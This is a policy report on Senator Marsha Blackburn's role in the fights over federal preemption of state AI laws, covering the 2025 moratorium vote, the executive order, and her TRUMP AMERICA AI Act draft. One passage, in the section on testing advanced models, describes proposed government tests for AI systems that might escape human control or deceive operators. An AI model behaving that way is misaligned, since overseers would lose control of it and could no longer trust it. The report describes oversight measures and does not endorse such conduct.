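# Marsha Blackburn and the federal attempts to override state AI laws after July 2025

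## The July 2025 vote and Blackburn's condition for preemption

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who has represented Tennessee in the US Senate since 2019, has been a central figure since the summer of 2025 in a dispute over whether federal law should override state laws on artificial intelligence. Congress has legislated very little on AI, while states have passed laws on chatbots, deepfakes in political advertising and software that sets rents. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision that would have kept states from making or enforcing such laws for ten years. Blackburn had agreed to a softer version two days earlier and then withdrew. Supporters of overriding state laws tried again late that year through the annual defense bill and an executive order. Blackburn wrote her own federal AI bill, and in 2026 she negotiated over what Congress might offer in exchange for overriding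 the states. Her position goes back to a statement she issued when the 2025 deal fell apart.

### Preemption, moratoriums, floors and ceilings

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. It did so in the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stops states from taxing internet access.

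A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing laws for a fixed time and puts no federal rules in their place. Under the 2025 proposal, for example, Colorado could have lost the power to enforce its law on discrimination by AI systems. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper for the Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) draws this distinction between a moratorium and preemption but adds that the proposal's practical effect would have been much like that of very broad preemption.

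Congress can write a federal standard as a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The Clean Air Act, for example, sets national limits but preserves California's authority to adopt stricter rules for vehicles, which the state has used. The House's 2026 package on children's online safety, the KIDS Act, began as a ceiling. Its March language would have stopped states from enacting or enforcing their own laws on the subject. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a bipartisan deal in June turned it into a floor.

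### The case for one national rule

Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested the moratorium at a hearing in May 2025 and wrote the Senate's version. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued for a single national rule.

Their case, which much of the industry shares, is that an AI product usually reaches every state at once, so a developer facing fifty legislatures must build for the strictest of them, maintain several versions or stay out of some markets. A large company can afford to do that, but a start-up may not be able to. The moratorium's supporters also argued that time spent on compliance is time lost in the competition with China, the Nashville public radio station WPLN reported. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of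 state AI laws then in force at nearly 100, with nearly 1,000 more on the way.

Alvarez grants that the small firms' complaint may have some basis, but replies that large companies stand to gain at least as much from preemption. She adds that many of the firms now complaining of a patchwork opposed the federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules. She also argues that Congress usually acts in response to real conflicts between states. The firms' opposition to the privacy bills casts doubt on their sincerity more than on their claim that fifty sets of rules are expensive, which is plausibly true. Still, the figure of 1,000 counts proposals, and most state bills never pass. The 2025 moratorium also did not include a uniform national rule.

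### The June 29 compromise and the vote

Cruz attached the moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans were passing the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but limits bills to budget matters. To meet that limit, Cruz tied the moratorium to $500 million for AI infrastructure within the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion federal fund for state broadband.

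Observers disagreed about how much pressure this put on states. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the provision would have restricted only states that took money from the new $500 million. Alvarez reads the text as likely covering the whole BEAD program. So did Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, who warned that the Commerce Secretary could make states take the new money or lose the rest. If she was right, a state that wanted to keep its AI laws might have had to give up its broadband plans rather than just decline a modest grant.

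Some Republicans also objected because they valued their own states' AI rules and disliked the risk to internet grants (Axios, 2025). Blackburn first offered Cruz a shorter pause with exemptions. When that failed, her office announced on June 27 that she would move to strike the provision (Axios, *Scoop*, 2025).

Two days later she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban from ten years to five and exempt certain state laws, including those on children's online safety and on a person's name, image and likeness. Blackburn said in a statement Axios published that the change would spare laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals."

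The trouble lay in the text's exemption for "generally applicable" laws, which ordinarily means laws, such as those on fraud, that cover everyone and do not single out AI. The text listed examples, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness, but it also required that an exempt law address AI systems "without undue or disproportionate burden."

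That evening two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025), explained in *The AI Moratorium* why the test probably undid the exemptions. A comma separates the test from the list, which suggests that the test applies to every item and not only the last, the common law. Applying it only to the common law would also make little sense, since such a general body of law is unlikely to burden AI in particular. A statute against AI voice clones would fail the test and be blocked by the moratorium, because it places a disproportionate burden on AI companies by design. Arnold and Bullock allowed that a court might read the sentence differently, but they expected that even then any company facing enforcement could sue, and states would have had to defend each law in court.

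Cantwell went further in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, arguing that the amendment's wording endangered lawsuits against social media companies over harm to children, as well as robocall laws, including one Arkansas has had since 1981. She opposed the amendment and was describing its worst case, and a court might well have rejected parts of her argument. Her simpler examples are harder to rebut, such as a law that makes a company disclose that its chatbot is not human, because such a law burdens only AI.

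Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it. She and Cantwell then sponsored the amendment to strike, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

The tally overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision once the compromise was dead. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* quotes him saying that the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck with it. "Easily" is doubtful, but she may well have been the deciding vote. Axios calculated that the amendment needed four Republican votes if every Democrat voted to strike. According to Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, four Republican senators, including Blackburn, had vocally opposed the provision from the start. With only the other three joining the Democrats,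 the amendment would have failed.

After Blackburn broke her deal with Cruz, the AI lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that her withdrawal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" behind the children's online safety bill she cared about most. Cruz's committee handles such bills.

### What Blackburn asked for

In her statement on withdrawing, Blackburn said Congress could not "block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until it passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework."

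By saying "until," Blackburn accepted that Congress may override state AI laws and did not claim that regulating AI belongs to the states. She objected that the moratorium would have removed state protections before any federal ones existed. She also objected to its content, because the federal laws she named are ones that restrain technology companies. Some of her allies wanted the states to have a more lasting role. In the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, thanked her for her commitment to the states as "checks" on powerful corporations. Blackburn herself described the states as "standing in the gap," a role Congress could end by passing its own laws.

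Blackburn spelled this out a week later in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (2025), where she added a third item to the list, the NO FAKES Act on digital copies of people. She also described a process in which states try different approaches and Congress then, "if necessary," adopts the best as national standards. CNBC's Ian Thomas quotes her calling a federal preemption standard "imperative." By December 2025, when she announced her own bill, she was promising "one federal rulebook for AI" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

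Blackburn's condition is loosely worded. The word "like" leaves her list of laws open, and none of the laws she named covers subjects such as discrimination by hiring software or disclosure of training data. She did not say whether passing her bills would justify overriding state laws on those subjects too. How much state law the bills themselves would displace is also less clear than the phrase "federally preemptive" suggests.

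### The Kids Online Safety Act

KOSA would mainly cover social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming. The core of the Senate version is a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The text then before the Senate, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications, to prevent and mitigate certain harms to people under 17. These harms include eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, sexual exploitation, and clinically diagnosable depression or anxiety related to compulsive use. The duty would apply only where a reasonable person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributed to it.

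The bill would also require platforms to let minors limit who can contact them and opt out of personalized recommendations, with the most protective settings on by default. Parents would get tools to restrict purchases and screen time.

Civil liberties groups argue that the duty of care might violate the First Amendment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) notes. They fear that a platform facing liability for eating disorders will delete lawful discussion of them. The bill's drafters tried to address this by providing that a platform would not have to stop a minor from deliberately searching for content, and that no government body could enforce the duty based on a user's viewpoint. Courts would have to decide whether these limits are enough, and a cautious company might still delete more than the law requires.

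The KIDS Act, which the House passed in June 2026, has a section on the same subject as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) but without the duty of care. It would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms that leaves out eating disorders, suicidal behavior, depression and compulsive use. In the *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, published by her office, Blackburn and her Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, refused to accept "hollow reforms." A law with KOSA's name would therefore not necessarily satisfy her.

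The Senate text of KOSA overrides a state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states give minors greater protection. Passing it would meet part of Blackburn's condition but give Cruz and Sacks almost none of the uniformity they wanted.

### NO FAKES and Tennessee's musicians

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Under the version that Blackburn and her co-sponsors introduced in May 2026, people and companies that distribute an unauthorized replica would be liable, as would platforms that host one knowing it is unauthorized. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), statutory damages would be $5,000 to $25,000 per replica. Online services could avoid liability by taking replicas down after notice. The exceptions include news reporting, documentaries, parody and criticism.

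Blackburn's interest in this comes from Tennessee's music industry, which supports more than 61,000 jobs and adds $5.8 billion to the state's economy, according to the Office of the Governor of Tennessee's *PHOTOS* (2024). In March 2024 Governor Bill Lee signed the ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), which added voice to the name, photograph and likeness that Tennessee already protected. Tennessee is one of only three states that treat these as a person's property, according to Fortune (2024). The act also covers the makers of software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization, as quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Tennessee Leads the Charge in Codifying Legislation to Combat AI Misuse* (2024). Arnold and Bullock expected the 2025 compromise to block this law, so Tennessee would probably have lost the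 protection that Blackburn had entered the negotiation to save.

NO FAKES would displace much more state law than KOSA would. Its sponsors list "preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas" among its purposes (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026). But it exempts state replica laws that existed on January 2, 2025, and Byte Back concludes that the ELVIS Act would likely survive for that reason. A state's first replica law, if passed in 2026, would not be exempt unless it dealt specifically with sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

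## The defense bill and the executive order of late 2025

By November 2025 Congress had passed none of the laws that Blackburn wanted in exchange for preemption. But supporters of preemption tried again through the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). When that attempt failed, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

### The defense bill

According to *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025), the NDAA for fiscal 2026 covered nearly $1 trillion in defense spending. Such a bill suits a measure that could not pass alone, because a member who objects to one provision has to vote against the whole bill to stop it. Negotiators from the two chambers also settle the final text, so they can add a provision without a hearing or a separate vote. The budget rules that had made Cruz tie his moratorium to broadband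 money did not apply either. But the NDAA normally needs sixty votes to advance in the Senate, more than the Republicans had. MeriTalk quotes two Democratic senators, Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren, reminding their colleagues that Democrats had "direct control" over whether the moratorium became law.

The plan surfaced on November 17, when news reports said House Republican leaders were actively considering it, and Trump backed it online the next day, according to Alvarez. "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," he wrote, in a post quoted in Neenan's *Scalise* (2025). He warned that China would otherwise catch up, and accused some states of trying to embed "DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in AI models. Cruz and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, circulated legislative language in Congress. A coalition of technology companies lobbied for it with Sacks's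 backing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

The sponsors did not make that language public, and Neenan could not say what it would have contained even after Scalise had given up on it. The secrecy probably hurt the sponsors. In June, the exemptions in the Blackburn-Cruz compromise had looked generous until lawyers read the clause that followed them, so a promise to preserve state laws protecting children meant little without the wording.

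Opponents therefore argued mostly against the earlier moratorium. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the bill, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). They cited scams, chatbots that feed delusions and chatbots that engage children in inappropriate ways, and feared that states would no longer be able to respond quickly to new dangers. Particle.news' *Bid to Block State AI Laws Escalates With NDAA Push* reported 36 signers. More than 280 state lawmakers, some of them Republicans, sent their own letter.

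Rep. Matsui (2025) and dozens of other House Democrats objected to the procedure as well as the policy, because the Senate had already rejected the idea and the NDAA would let it bypass the regular committees. They cited Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the voice and likeness law that Blackburn had tried to protect in June, to show that both Republican and Democratic states were writing sensible rules. They also cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security. The survey is weaker evidence against preemption than they suggested, because a federal law could satisfy the same people.

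Republicans were divided. Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had opposed the moratorium proposed that summer, and several Republican governors fought the new attempt. But Trump's endorsement had made opposition riskier. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had praised Blackburn and Hawley in June for resisting the moratorium. When Adams asked about the moratorium's return, Sanders's office replied that she "supports President Trump's leadership to unleash American AI dominance."

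Trump's support was not enough. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the proposal had "lost its momentum." On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit," but said leaders were looking at other places.

In a statement that Fox News published, a spokesperson for Blackburn said that she would keep working to pass "federal standards to govern the virtual space" and rein in technology companies that prey on children. The spokesperson also said that Blackburn wanted a framework to "protect children, consumers, creators, and conservatives," which was her July position with consumers added. The statement did not address the defense bill directly.

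### What the order could and could not do

The news site Transformer posted a draft of the executive order on November 19, Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported. Trump signed the final version on December 11, with Cruz and Sacks beside him. The Federal Register published it as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

An executive order is a president's instructions to federal officials and cannot itself preempt state law. A federal agency can override state law by regulation, but generally only where Congress has given it that power. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, notes that the order does not claim to preempt state law itself. The order calls on Congress to create a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, until then, directs officials to challenge state laws in court, put states' federal funding at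 risk and look for preemptive power in existing statutes.

The final order is almost the same in substance as the draft. The clearest changes are in the opening section on its purpose. The draft criticized by name Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety protocols. It also dismissed the risk of AI catastrophe as "purely speculative." The signed order criticizes only Colorado's law, drops the passage on catastrophe, and mentions child safety, which the draft had left out. Bullock thought these changes lowered the odds of federal action against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable."

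### The list and the lawsuits

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to list "onerous" state AI laws, including any that require models to alter "truthful outputs" or force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Much of the order depends on this list, which was meant to guide the Justice Department's lawsuits and determine which states would lose broadband money. Commerce missed the deadline and had still not released a list when the law firm Jenner & Block reviewed the order's progress after April 24, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

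The executive order gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The attorney general met that deadline, creating the task force on January 9 in the department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The order suggests two legal arguments for these challenges and leaves room for others.

One argument is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is called the dormant commerce clause. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had promoted this argument in September 2025. It relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule that cantaloupes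 grown in the state had to be packed there. *Pike* lets courts strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

Bullock doubts that this would work against the best-known AI laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that such challenges generally fail unless a state deliberately favors its own businesses. Laws like New York's RAISE Act treat developers the same wherever they are based. To win under *Pike*, the government would have to persuade a judge that a safety law does almost nothing to improve safety, and courts usually leave that judgment to legislatures.

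The order's other argument is that existing federal regulations preempt some state laws. But few federal AI regulations exist for a state law to conflict with. Bullock adds that a company facing large costs under such a law could have sued without the government's help, and he knew of no suit like that against the most prominent state laws.

The department's first move used a different argument, based on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law, which requires developers and users of AI systems in areas such as hiring and mortgage lending to guard against discrimination. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. It argued that the law violates equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex while exempting discrimination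 meant to increase diversity. That argument would be of little use against laws on chatbots or catastrophic risk.

Sacks defended the move on X, writing that models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (quoted in Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The department's announcement did not mention the task force, so it is unclear whether the task force was behind the intervention.

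Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block. The court never had to rule on the original law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement, based on notices to consumers, on May 14. This was the closest the order came to a victory, but Polis had wanted to replace the old law long before the suit. He had criticized it despite signing it, and Bullock notes that he was even willing to support broad federal preemption to get rid of it. The lawsuits may have sped up a retreat that was already likely.

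### Broadband money and other grants

Bullock thought the funding threat was the part of the order most likely to change what states did. Commerce had changed BEAD, the state broadband program, to favor the cheapest ways of connecting homes, which left over about $21 billion, or half the fund. States had hoped to spend this "non-deployment" money on things other than building networks, such as digital training. The order directs Commerce to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

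On the narrower reading of the summer's moratorium, only states that accepted new money would have been at risk. The order threatens money that Congress had already set aside for the states, and does so without a vote of Congress. This is also the order's legal weakness, because Congress provided a formula for dividing the fund and did not authorize Commerce to withhold shares over unrelated policies. To connect the two, the order asserts that a patchwork of AI laws endangers broadband projects, but it is hard to see how a disclosure rule for chatbots would prevent broadband construction.

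States had a recent precedent in a November 2025 ruling by a federal court in Rhode Island that the Transportation Department could not require states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. But the BEAD statute makes a challenge harder because it exempts the program's decisions from the usual law on arbitrary agency action and requires courts to uphold them unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might get around this by arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers. Bullock gave them "at least a decent chance" but noted that years of delay could deter a state from suing even if it would eventually win.

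The order also required every agency to decide whether it could deny its discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law might keep a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. Discretionary grants to state and local governments exceed $250 billion a year, but the rules differ by program, and most grants have no plausible connection to AI.

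Five days before the March deadline, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, postponed its guidance on which states might be ineligible for the broadband money and on how states could spend it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senators in February that states would keep the money. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* nonetheless found it unclear how the department would enforce the AI condition.

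In September NTIA announced another round of grants for building networks and left other uses to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). At the end of that month a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). So states were waiting whether they had strict AI laws or none. By June the Associated Press had found no sign that the White House had withheld money from any state over its AI laws (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

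### The FCC and the FTC

The order also assigned work to two independent agencies. It directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), Brendan Carr, to open a proceeding to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But Congress gave the FCC authority over telecommunications, and an AI model is not a telecommunications service. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility," Bullock notes. Attorneys general from 23 jurisdictions told the FCC that their AI laws had nothing to do with the entry or operation of telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*.

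After the order came out, Carr told Congress that the FCC would open the proceeding but was "open-minded on where that goes," FedScoop reported. His 90 days would begin only when Commerce published its list, so Commerce's delay also gave the FCC more time.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was due to explain by March 11 when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. On July 1 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement. The FTC (2026) reasoned that a company deceives customers if it skews a model's answers for undisclosed ideological ends. It believes a law like Colorado's pushes companies to do this, and concluded that such a law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a ..." Colorado's rewrite of its law did not end the dispute, because AI companies can still be held liable for discrimination that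 results from customers' use of their products, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC takes aim at AI accuracy* (2026) notes.

This argument has a gap, because if the deception lies in failing to disclose, a company could comply with both federal and state law by telling customers how it adjusts its model. Bullock had already made a similar point about the original Colorado law, adding that it covered only discrimination that was "unlawful" anyway. He could find no case in which the FTC had used its deception rule to preempt state civil rights or consumer laws. He made these points even though he thought Colorado's law was a bad one.

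The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the FTC had no power to preempt laws that Congress had left in place. It also warned that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by having a federal agency decide which AI answers are accurate enough. The statement was still a proposal in late November, and even a final version would not bind courts. Companies could cite it when they challenge state laws, which is probably its main use.

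### The request to Congress and Sacks's role

Finally, the order directed Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal AI law that would preempt conflicting state laws. It barred them from proposing to override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or states' own purchase and use of AI, and it allowed further exemptions. The White House published its recommendation in March 2026.

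The child safety exemption applies only to that recommendation. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. The White House said, however, that it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. Laws on voice and likeness, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, are not on the list of exemptions.

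Blackburn welcomed the order nonetheless. When she announced her own bill on December 19, she said that "instead of pushing AI amnesty," Trump had "rightfully called on Congress to pass federal standards and protections," according to her office. The order does ask for federal standards that protect children and copyright, among other things. But her reading was selective, because the order also directs officials to act against state laws before any such standards exist, which was her main objection to the moratorium in July.

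The order does not name its drafters, but it gives Sacks a role in all its major measures except the broadband notice. Officials must consult him on the lawsuits, the Commerce list, the review of grants and the work of both commissions. The leaked draft had not included him in the review of grants. Bullock wondered whether one busy adviser could examine every agency's programs but thought his involvement might make agencies somewhat more willing to withhold money.

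### Whether states stopped legislating

The administration also lobbied states directly. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah. It reports that the threat to broadband money led lawmakers in Virginia to hold back on AI legislation, even though Commerce had not listed any laws.

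The effect across the country was modest. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, although ten of the states that had passed none were still in session. Broadband money did not explain much of the drop. States with more BEAD funding had more to lose by passing AI laws, and those that had passed them did have less on average than the others ($742 million compared with $921 million). But the whole difference was due to California, which had not yet passed any AI laws in 2026 but was widely expected to do so later in the year. Counting it among the states with new laws reverses the comparison. Party control did not explain much either.

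The subjects of the new laws changed more than their number. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, eight of them under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Babwah Brennen suggests that the order may have steered states toward child safety and data centers by marking those subjects as safe, though he thinks both would have attracted attention anyway. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, the order's main target, almost disappeared. But governors were already blocking ambitious AI bills before Trump acted, so the order accounts for only part of the change.

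The administration opposed state laws on the most advanced models, and no exemption covered them. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the executive order came out. The act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 1, 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

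Illinois went further with SB 315, which its legislature passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. Asked about Trump's threat, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The governor signed it in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028. A handful of states considered similar bills in the first half of 2026, but only Illinois passed a full one. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections.

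## Blackburn's proposed federal law

Eight days after Trump signed the executive order, Blackburn announced the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a bill with the kind of federal rules she had said must come before preemption. The name is short for a longer title about eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos." Her office published only a five-page summary in December. A 291-page discussion draft followed on March 18, 2026, and the changes between the two matter a good deal to the states. A source told Axios that Blackburn had been working with the White House on the text and expected further negotiation (*Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*, 2026).

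### The "4 Cs"

The announcement from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), groups most of the draft's contents under "children, creators, conservatives, and communities."

The draft's child-safety provisions begin with a duty of care that protects users of any age. Chatbot developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent harms that a reasonable person would agree they could have foreseen, and the FTC would set minimum safeguards. The December version covered AI developers in general and required regular risk assessments. The March text covers only chatbots, although the March summary from Blackburn's office still refers to "AI developers." State attorneys general could sue a "covered platform" for breaching the duty, but that part of the bill does not define the term.

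The draft includes all of KOSA, which has a separate duty of care toward minors. State attorneys general could enforce KOSA's rules on safeguards and disclosure but not its duty of care, and they could not base a state-law suit on a breach of that duty.

The rules on children's use of chatbots come from another bill, the GUARD Act. Everyone who uses a chatbot would need an account and have to prove their age, and typing in a birth date would not be enough. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age. They would also have to bar anyone under 18 from "AI companions," meaning chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional closeness or therapy. A company that knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that encourages suicide could be fined up to $100,000 per offense.

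Two other parts apply well beyond children. One would let people sue AI developers for injuries, including financial loss and emotional distress. A developer would be liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it had taken every possible care. The other would repeal Section 230 two years after the proposal became law. Section 230 is the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. In December, Blackburn had proposed only to narrow it, mainly by removing that protection from platforms that purposefully facilitate criminal content.

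For creators, the draft includes the NO FAKES Act and provides that copying works without permission to train AI "shall not constitute fair use," the copyright exception that permits some unlicensed copying. This would settle a question now before the courts. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used their work could obtain a subpoena for the training records, and a court could presume copying if the developer did not comply.

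The December version would have let people sue any company that trained AI on their data without explicit consent. The data covered included browsing history, location and biometrics as well as copyrighted works. The March draft removes the right to sue, so it does much more for songwriters than for ordinary internet users. It also has no general privacy law, although in July 2025 Blackburn had named "an online privacy framework" as one of her conditions for accepting preemption.

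The provisions for conservatives require yearly independent audits to check "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. The audits proposed in December would also have covered other protected characteristics. Federal agencies could buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality."

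The bill's provisions for communities would require public companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many jobs they had cut, left unfilled or created because of AI. Large data centers would sign agreements with the Energy Department to pay for the new power they need, and the department could withhold federal incentives from companies that refused. This is less strict than the December version, which required operators to pay the full cost of their energy and water infrastructure.

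### Testing the most advanced models

The announcement also lists a federal testing program under "communities." Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part in Energy Department tests for signs that a system might escape human control, deceive its operators or help an adversary build weapons. On request, they would also have to hand over code, training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A developer that released a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

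The draft would require developers to participate in the program but not to pass it. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system, which might include licensing. It would also have to develop options for handling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization."

In December, the bill had also included, alongside this program, rules requiring large developers to write protocols for catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In return, it would have overridden state laws on the same subject. The March draft contains neither the rules nor the override.

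### What the draft would do to state law

Blackburn's draft bill deals with state AI laws subject by subject and has no general clause overriding them, although she promised "one federal rulebook." Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) describes the draft as an answer to Trump's call for a federal law "in lieu of state regulations."

| Part of the draft | Operative words | Effect on state law |
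|---|---|---|
| KOSA (Title IV) | Overrides state law "only to the extent" of a conflict | A floor: states may give minors "greater protection" |
| Children's chatbots (Title V) | Leaves in force any state law "at least as protective" of chatbot users | A floor |
| Liability for AI harms (Title VII) | "supersedes State law only where State law conflicts" | Narrow, but does not say whether states may be stricter |
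| NO FAKES (Title XII) | "shall preempt any cause of action under State law" over digital replicas in expressive works | A ceiling for most new laws; existing laws survive |
| The whole act (Title XVII) | Does not preempt "any generally applicable law" | Keeps laws such as those on fraud or negligence |

The other titles, including those on the chatbot duty of care, model testing and bias audits, have no preemption clause of their own. Without one, federal law usually overrides a state law only if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. A state could therefore probably keep a law against algorithmic discrimination like Colorado's original one, which was the executive order's main target.

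The liability title is the hardest to classify. Unlike KOSA, it has no sentence protecting stricter state laws. Under it, someone suing over a defective design would normally have to prove that a safer design was available. A developer could argue that a state rule without this requirement conflicts with the federal one. But most product liability law is common law, which judges develop case by case, and the last clause in the table expressly protects "a body of common law."

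That last clause may protect more than Blackburn intended. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision," so it should prevail over the NO FAKES clause where the two conflict. In many states the right to control one's voice and likeness comes partly from common law. A singer might be able to bring a new kind of common-law claim over a voice clone, even though the NO FAKES title is supposed to stop new state claims. A court could avoid this by deciding that a right covering only voices and likenesses is not "generally applicable." The clause also omits the test of "undue or disproportionate burden" that had probably nullified the exemptions in the Blackburn-Cruz compromise.

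### The White House framework

On March 20, two days after the draft came out, the White House released a four-page National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the recommendation to Congress that the executive order had called for. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) compares the framework with Blackburn's draft.

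The White House framework asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." States could still enforce generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers. They could also decide where data centers go and set rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate the development of AI, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon," or penalize developers when other people use their models to break the law. The White House also wants federal regulation to come mostly from existing agencies and industry standards, with no new rulemaking body.

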